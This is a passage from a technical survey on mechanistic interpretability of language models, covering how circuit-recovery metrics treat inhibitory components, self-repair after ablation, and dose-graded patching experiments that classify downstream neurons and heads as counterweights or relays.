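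Which circuits score well depends on how a benchmark treats overshoot, where recovery exceeds the full model's score of 1. Mueller and colleagues compute recovery at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and summarise the curve in two ways. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards finding components that help and increases further when recovery exceeds 1. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model's score. They recommend the second for explaining everything a model does on a task, including the parts that work against the answer. To match these aims, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) selects components by signed effect for the first measure and by absolute effect for the second.

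But the second measure can also penalise a method because it finds inhibitors, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes. In the table above, for example, head 11.4 has the fourth-largest absolute effect, so a correct ranking by size adds it fourth. Adding it moves recovery from 105% to 76%, which is further from 100%, even though the head is an important part of the circuit.

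The choice of summary score can reverse a comparison between methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their search method with an earlier one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the larger area under the curve, mostly because its circuits overshot full recovery. When the score was instead one minus the distance from full recovery, summed over the twelve combinations, MAttr scored 1.0 and their method scored 9.1. Their own summary score caps recovery at 1 and gives more weight to small circuits. The cap removes the reward for overshooting, but a circuit without inhibitors can still get the maximum score.

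This may be why rankings by signed effect did better in their main tests than rankings by absolute effect. With exact patching of single heads, the signed ranking scored 0.59 on recovery and the absolute ranking 0.50, while on the damage done by removing the circuit they scored 0.64 and 0.56. Including inhibitors in the circuit worsens both results, because inhibitors lower the score when the circuit runs alone and removing them offsets some of the damage. A method can therefore score higher on these tests by leaving out components that a full explanation needs.

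*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits can match a model's score, but one that also includes every important component should be nearly unique. Scoring the whole output distribution by KL divergence helps check whether a circuit includes all of these components. A more direct check is returning omitted components to the circuit one at a time and recording the sign of each change.

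*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did this for a task in which the example sums have answers that are one too high and the model has to continue the pattern. The original circuit recovered 78% of the behaviour. Seven omitted heads each changed that figure by more than 1.5 percentage points, six raising it and one lowering it. Adding the six raised recovery to 89%, and then adding the seventh lowered it to 82%. The seventh head, 36.6, has the same attention pattern as several of the heads that help, and the best-scoring circuit leaves it out, so neither would have shown that it is an inhibitor.

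## Experiments that vary the size of the intervention

Most of the experiments so far compare a component's clean activation with a single replacement, so they can't show how the rest of the network responds to activations in between. This matters for inhibitors because the strength and even the sign of a later component's effect can depend on how much signal it receives from an earlier one. Researchers first observed this dependence in self-repair.

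### Suppressors that relax

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found compensate for an ablation by contributing more to the correct answer. A later component can also compensate by subtracting less from the answer's logit than it did before the ablation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component P adds x to the correct answer's logit, and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x. If x is 2, N subtracts 1.4. When a researcher zeroes P, N's contribution may also go to zero, so the logit falls by only 0.6. P then looks less than a third as strong as its direct effect.

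N's measured effect also changes. Zeroing N in the intact model raises the logit by 1.4, so N is suppressive. Zeroing N after P has gone changes nothing. Rushing and Nanda define the compensation as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect,

which here is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4. The six heads that erase head 0.2's output in Janiak and colleagues' four-layer model are a real case of N.

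In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They ran it on 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated one attention layer at a time, taking replacement values from 15 other prompts. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's top answer, and late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering that answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing such compensation.

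When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, nearly all of the compensation came from feed-forward layers that relaxed. The compensation also grew with the size of the loss, and a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of its variation across prompts.

Rushing and Nanda found less consistent self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, ablating many of the late heads changed the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, on average over a million tokens. For individual tokens in a related model, the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's direct effect, and in the latter case removing the head improved the prediction. The neurons responsible also varied. After one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded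 that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

One of the mechanisms they did identify involves no component at all. The model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves every remaining contribution slightly larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

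change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 points above the average, a head has a direct effect of 0.15, and zeroing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. Zeroing the head then raises the logit by 0.2 − 0.153, or about 0.05, so the head looks suppressive under zero ablation even though it directly supports the answer. Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later head or feed-forward layer could have caused them. They estimate that rescaling contributes around 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, so the figure is only a rough guide.

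In a small graded experiment, they also added a head's output back into the residual stream that the head reads, at one, three and five times its original size. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium then wrote less towards the correct token, and the reduction grew in proportion to the amount added. This head responds to the amount of a signal, and a plain ablation would have tested only one amount.

### Replacement values as doses

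Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair comes from suppressors like N, which oppose an earlier component in the intact model and oppose it less after it is ablated. Alternatively, the later component could switch on when the signal disappears. A single ablation can't separate the two accounts, because the later component would contribute more afterwards under either one. Varying the size of the intervention can separate them, because the contribution should change gradually under the first account, but stay flat and then jump under the second.

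To compare sizes, they use the scale described earlier, on which the clean activation is at +1 and the opposite statement's is at −1. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then m = 3 for both statements, and Δ is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one.

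| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | 4 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation from the partner | 2 or 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean over an unbalanced dataset | 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | +3 |

Only the midpoint removes the neuron's information about which statement is true. The mean of 3.5 halves the signal on the true statement and reverses it at half strength on the false one. Zero triples the signal on both statements, but reverses its direction only on the true one.

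The dose depends on the difference between the two activations as well as on the value patched in. If the two activations were 3.1 and 2.9, the midpoint would still be 3, but zero ablation of the true statement would have a dose of −30.

### Counterweights and relays

The experiments involve two components with different jobs. The researcher sets the dose of an upstream component, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, and then measures the effect of a downstream component at that dose. For a true statement, the steps are:

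1. Set the core to the chosen dose and record the score.
2. Run the false partner with its core at the same dose, and save the downstream component's activation.
3. Return to the true statement, leave its core at the chosen dose, write in the saved activation and record the score again.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

The result is the downstream component's effect relative to its value on the partner statement. The core's dose is applied in the same run where this effect is measured, so any change in the effect as the dose varies is the interaction between the core and the downstream component.

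Ahmad and colleagues propose that this effect follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ shows how the downstream component responds to the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive γ is a *relay*. The intercept, own, is the effect that remains at the neutral dose, when the core has the same activation on both statements and so can't help distinguish them. This effect comes from information that reaches the downstream component by other routes.

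If own = 1 and γ = −3, the effect in the intact model (λ = 1) is 1 − 3 = −2, so the component opposes the answer. At the neutral dose the effect is +1, so the component supports it. The effect is zero at λ = 1/3. A researcher who measured the effect only before and after neutralising the core might report that the component had changed from an inhibitor into a backup, although neither own nor γ changed.

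"Counterweight" doesn't mean the same as "suppressive", because the label depends only on the slope:

| own | γ | Label | Effect in the intact model | Effect at the neutral dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | Counterweight | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | −3 | Counterweight | −4 | −1 |
| +5 | −3 | Counterweight | +2 | +5 |
| −1 | +3 | Relay | +2 | −1 |

One direction in an attention head of Mistral-7B is an example of the third kind. It has a fitted own of +0.302 and a γ of −0.083, so it supports the answer in the intact model and would support it more without the core's signal.

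### Measurements in four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt gave a factual statement and asked whether it was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in naming another attribute of the same type. The score was the average logit for variants of the correct verdict, such as "True" and "true", minus the average for variants of the wrong one. They kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

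The core was one neuron in Llama and two neurons in each of the other models. Replacing the core's activation with its value on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the score.

The downstream components were smaller than most of those in earlier sections. Each was a *direction*, a component that adds a varying amount of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Most were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or feed-forward layers. Of the 81 directions that a core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

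The count of 68 out of 81 includes every direction with a nonzero slope, regardless of how well a line fit the data, so it does not show how many directions had a straight response. The evidence for a line comes from a second test, in which Ahmad and colleagues fitted each direction at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured it at +½ and −½. They allowed different values of own for true and false statements but required a common slope.

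| Model | Directions with a reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18 of 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 of 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 19 of 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

R² is the share of the variation in the new measurements that the lines predicted. The typical error was about 9% of a direction's range. The lines would not usually predict this accurately if components stayed flat and then jumped, so the results favour a gradual response.

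These measurements don't establish that the response is exactly linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error, weighted by the precision of each measurement, and joining neighbouring points had about a quarter. Ahmad and colleagues report both comparisons and treat the line as a good first approximation. The curvature barely changed the estimated slopes, and no slope changed sign when they added the two extra doses.

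### Where the effects cross zero

The paper's most striking examples are four neurons, one per model, that oppose the verdict in the intact model and support it when the core's dose is low enough. The effects below add the results for true and false statements:

| Neuron | Intact (+1) | Full swap (−1) | Largest dose (−7) | Crosses zero near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 23.8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
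| Gemma 38.7088 | −2.14 | +1.09 | +3.94 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 27.13033 | −5.74 | −1.01 | +8.73 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 31.8773 | −1.52 | +0.07 | +3.17 | −0.9 |

The neurons differ greatly in importance. In the intact models, the Qwen neuron's opposition equals about 31% of its model's whole score, while the Llama neuron's equals about 1%.

The effects of all four neurons cross zero past the neutral dose. Neutralising the core therefore weakens their push against the correct verdict but doesn't reverse it. They push towards the correct verdict only once the core carries a signal for the wrong one. This need not mean that they have taken over the core's function, because a neuron that always pushes against the core's signal will help whenever that signal is wrong.

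Ahmad and colleagues consider the line reliable between −1 and +1. The Qwen neuron crosses outside that range, which is not unusual. They compared predicted and observed crossings for 53 of the 68 directions, and 32 of the crossings were below −1. All 13 crossings in Llama were inside the range, but only 8 of the 40 in the other models were.

Beyond −1, the core carries more than the full signal of the opposite statement, and the measured doses are far apart, at −3, −5 and −7. The median gap between the predicted and observed crossings was about 0.04 on the λ scale inside the range and 0.4 outside it. For one Mistral neuron, 31.13669, the line predicts a crossing near −9, but the observed crossing is near −2.8. The sign does change in such cases, but the line predicts the location of the change poorly.

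Rescaling can't explain these sign changes, because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number. Ahmad and colleagues measured the change in the final divisor for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen neurons and found that it could explain at most 4.5% of the increase in the neurons' effects. Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure is consistent with this, because deleting a contribution usually shortens the final vector, while swapping in an opposite signal doesn't necessarily do so.

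### What an ordinary ablation would show

The formula for λ may not predict the result of every ablation. If zeroing the core amounts to a dose of −3, the predicted downstream effect is own − 3γ, but −3 is outside the reliable range. Ordinary ablation also differs from these experiments in another way.

In Ahmad and colleagues' procedure, a true statement and its false partner have the same dose but usually different activations. At a dose of +½, the example neuron is at 3.5 on the true statement and 2.5 on the false one. An ordinary ablation writes the same number into both, so their doses have opposite signs. An appendix to Ahmad and colleagues covers this case. Let u be the core's dose on the statement that provides the score, and w its dose on the partner that provides the downstream activation. Then, in the linear model,

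E = own + γ(u + w)/2.

Zero ablation of both runs gives u = −3 and w = +3, so E = own. The mean of 3.5, or any other constant, gives the same result. When the core has the same value on both statements, it gives the downstream component no information about which is true. A constant replacement can therefore remove a counterweight's opposition to the core but can't turn that opposition into support.

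Whether the downstream component's overall sign changes then depends on own. With own = 1 and γ = −3, the effect rises from −2 to +1. The four neurons in the last table have negative own, so the linear model predicts that they would still oppose the verdict after zero or mean ablation of the core, but less strongly.

The effect also depends on which run supplies the partner activation. Suppose the researcher replaces the core with 3.5 in the scored run but takes the downstream activation from an untouched run of the partner. Then w = 1, and for own = 1 and γ = −3, the effect is −1.25 on the true statement and +0.25 on the false one. If both runs had used 3.5, the effect would have been +1 on both statements. The scored run's core is replaced with 3.5 in both cases, and only the baseline for the downstream component differs.

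Ahmad and colleagues used recorded activations to calculate where zero, mean and resample ablation fall on the axis. They report no runs with those ablations to test whether the downstream effects match the line. The calculated doses show how poorly researchers control the size of an ordinary ablation. With a balanced dataset, mean ablation is neutral on average, but the dose for individual pairs was up to 5.1 from zero. For resampling from a balanced pool, the standard deviation of the dose was between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the core.

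Part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found could come from such variation, because a downstream component with a fixed slope would compensate by a different amount for each donor. Nobody has tested this on their data, and the variation would not by itself explain why different neurons compensate on different prompts.

### The heads of the indirect object circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to a circuit that other researchers had mapped. The core was the pair of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Each of the 300 prompt pairs used the same sentence with the two names exchanged. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them:

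| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
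| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No |

The roles come from Ahmad and colleagues, although head 11.6 is not among the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed. A head counted in this experiment only if it had both a reliable slope and a nearly straight response, and all seven that qualified are counterweights.

Head 10.7 accounts for 71% of the sum of the seven slopes. Copy suppression predicts a strong negative slope for this head, because it should suppress the correct name less when the name movers favour that name less. Reduced suppression by head 10.7 may therefore contribute more to the circuit's repair than the backup name movers do, at least when the intervention does not act on name mover 10.0.

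Head 11.10 had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that much of the core's influence on it passed through head 10.7. When they added 10.7 to the core, so that they controlled its dose too, the response of 11.10 became almost straight, with a slope nearly four times as steep. A downstream component's slope therefore depends on the choice of core, and adding one head to the core can change it considerably.

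As a check, they measured heads that the core can't influence because they come earlier or in the same layer. None had a reliable slope in the main analysis. The separation between reachable and unreachable heads was less secure when they refitted the lines without the intact model's measurements. One unreachable head then had a reliable slope, and two reachable heads no longer did.

### Relaxation or recruitment

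Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is the release of a coupling that was already active. This fits head 10.7 and the four neurons well, because they all oppose the answer in the intact model and oppose it less as the core's signal weakens.

It fits the backup name movers less clearly, since they contribute little until the name movers are gone. If a backup head has no effect in the intact model, then own + γ = 0. With a γ of −0.127, like that of head 11.2, own would be +0.127, and the head's effect would grow from zero to +0.127 as the core's signal fell to neutral. A straight line describes this growth, but many people would call it recruitment. A straight-line response rules out a sudden switch, but it doesn't show whether a component was holding back an existing contribution or making a new one in proportion to the lost signal.

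The line also doesn't rule out switches elsewhere. Of the 13 directions without a reliable slope in the four larger models, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues say a component would be a real exception to their account if it had no measurable coupling in the intact model and became active only under ablation.

They chose the directions from the model's weights, keeping those that most strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false", "wrong" and "genuine". They fixed the list in advance so that the directions' responses could not influence the selection. But the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes only this selection. Components that affect the verdict without writing recognisable words might have a different balance. The task is also narrow, with a single verdict token and only prompts that the models answer correctly.

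The weights give some independent evidence that the slopes reflect the network's structure. Directions that read more strongly from the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The strength of this reading was about as closely related to the size of a direction's effect in the intact model, so it may not be specific to the slope. It also has no sign, so a researcher still has to intervene to tell whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. Untuned versions of the four models contained many of the same counterweights, so instruction tuning did not create them.

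A researcher can also measure how an effect changes with dose without assuming a particular curve. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) describes a scan of doses in which 0 is the unpatched model, 1 is a patch of normal strength and negative values reverse the patch. The scan yields a rank correlation between dose and progress towards the target output, which is positive if progress tends to rise with the dose and negative if it tends to fall. This avoids fitting a line to a response that levels off, but it doesn't show where the effect crosses zero. Effects of −3, −2 and −1 at three increasing doses have the same rank correlation as effects of −1, 0 and +1. To see whether a component ever changes from suppressive to supportive, a reader needs the effect at each dose.
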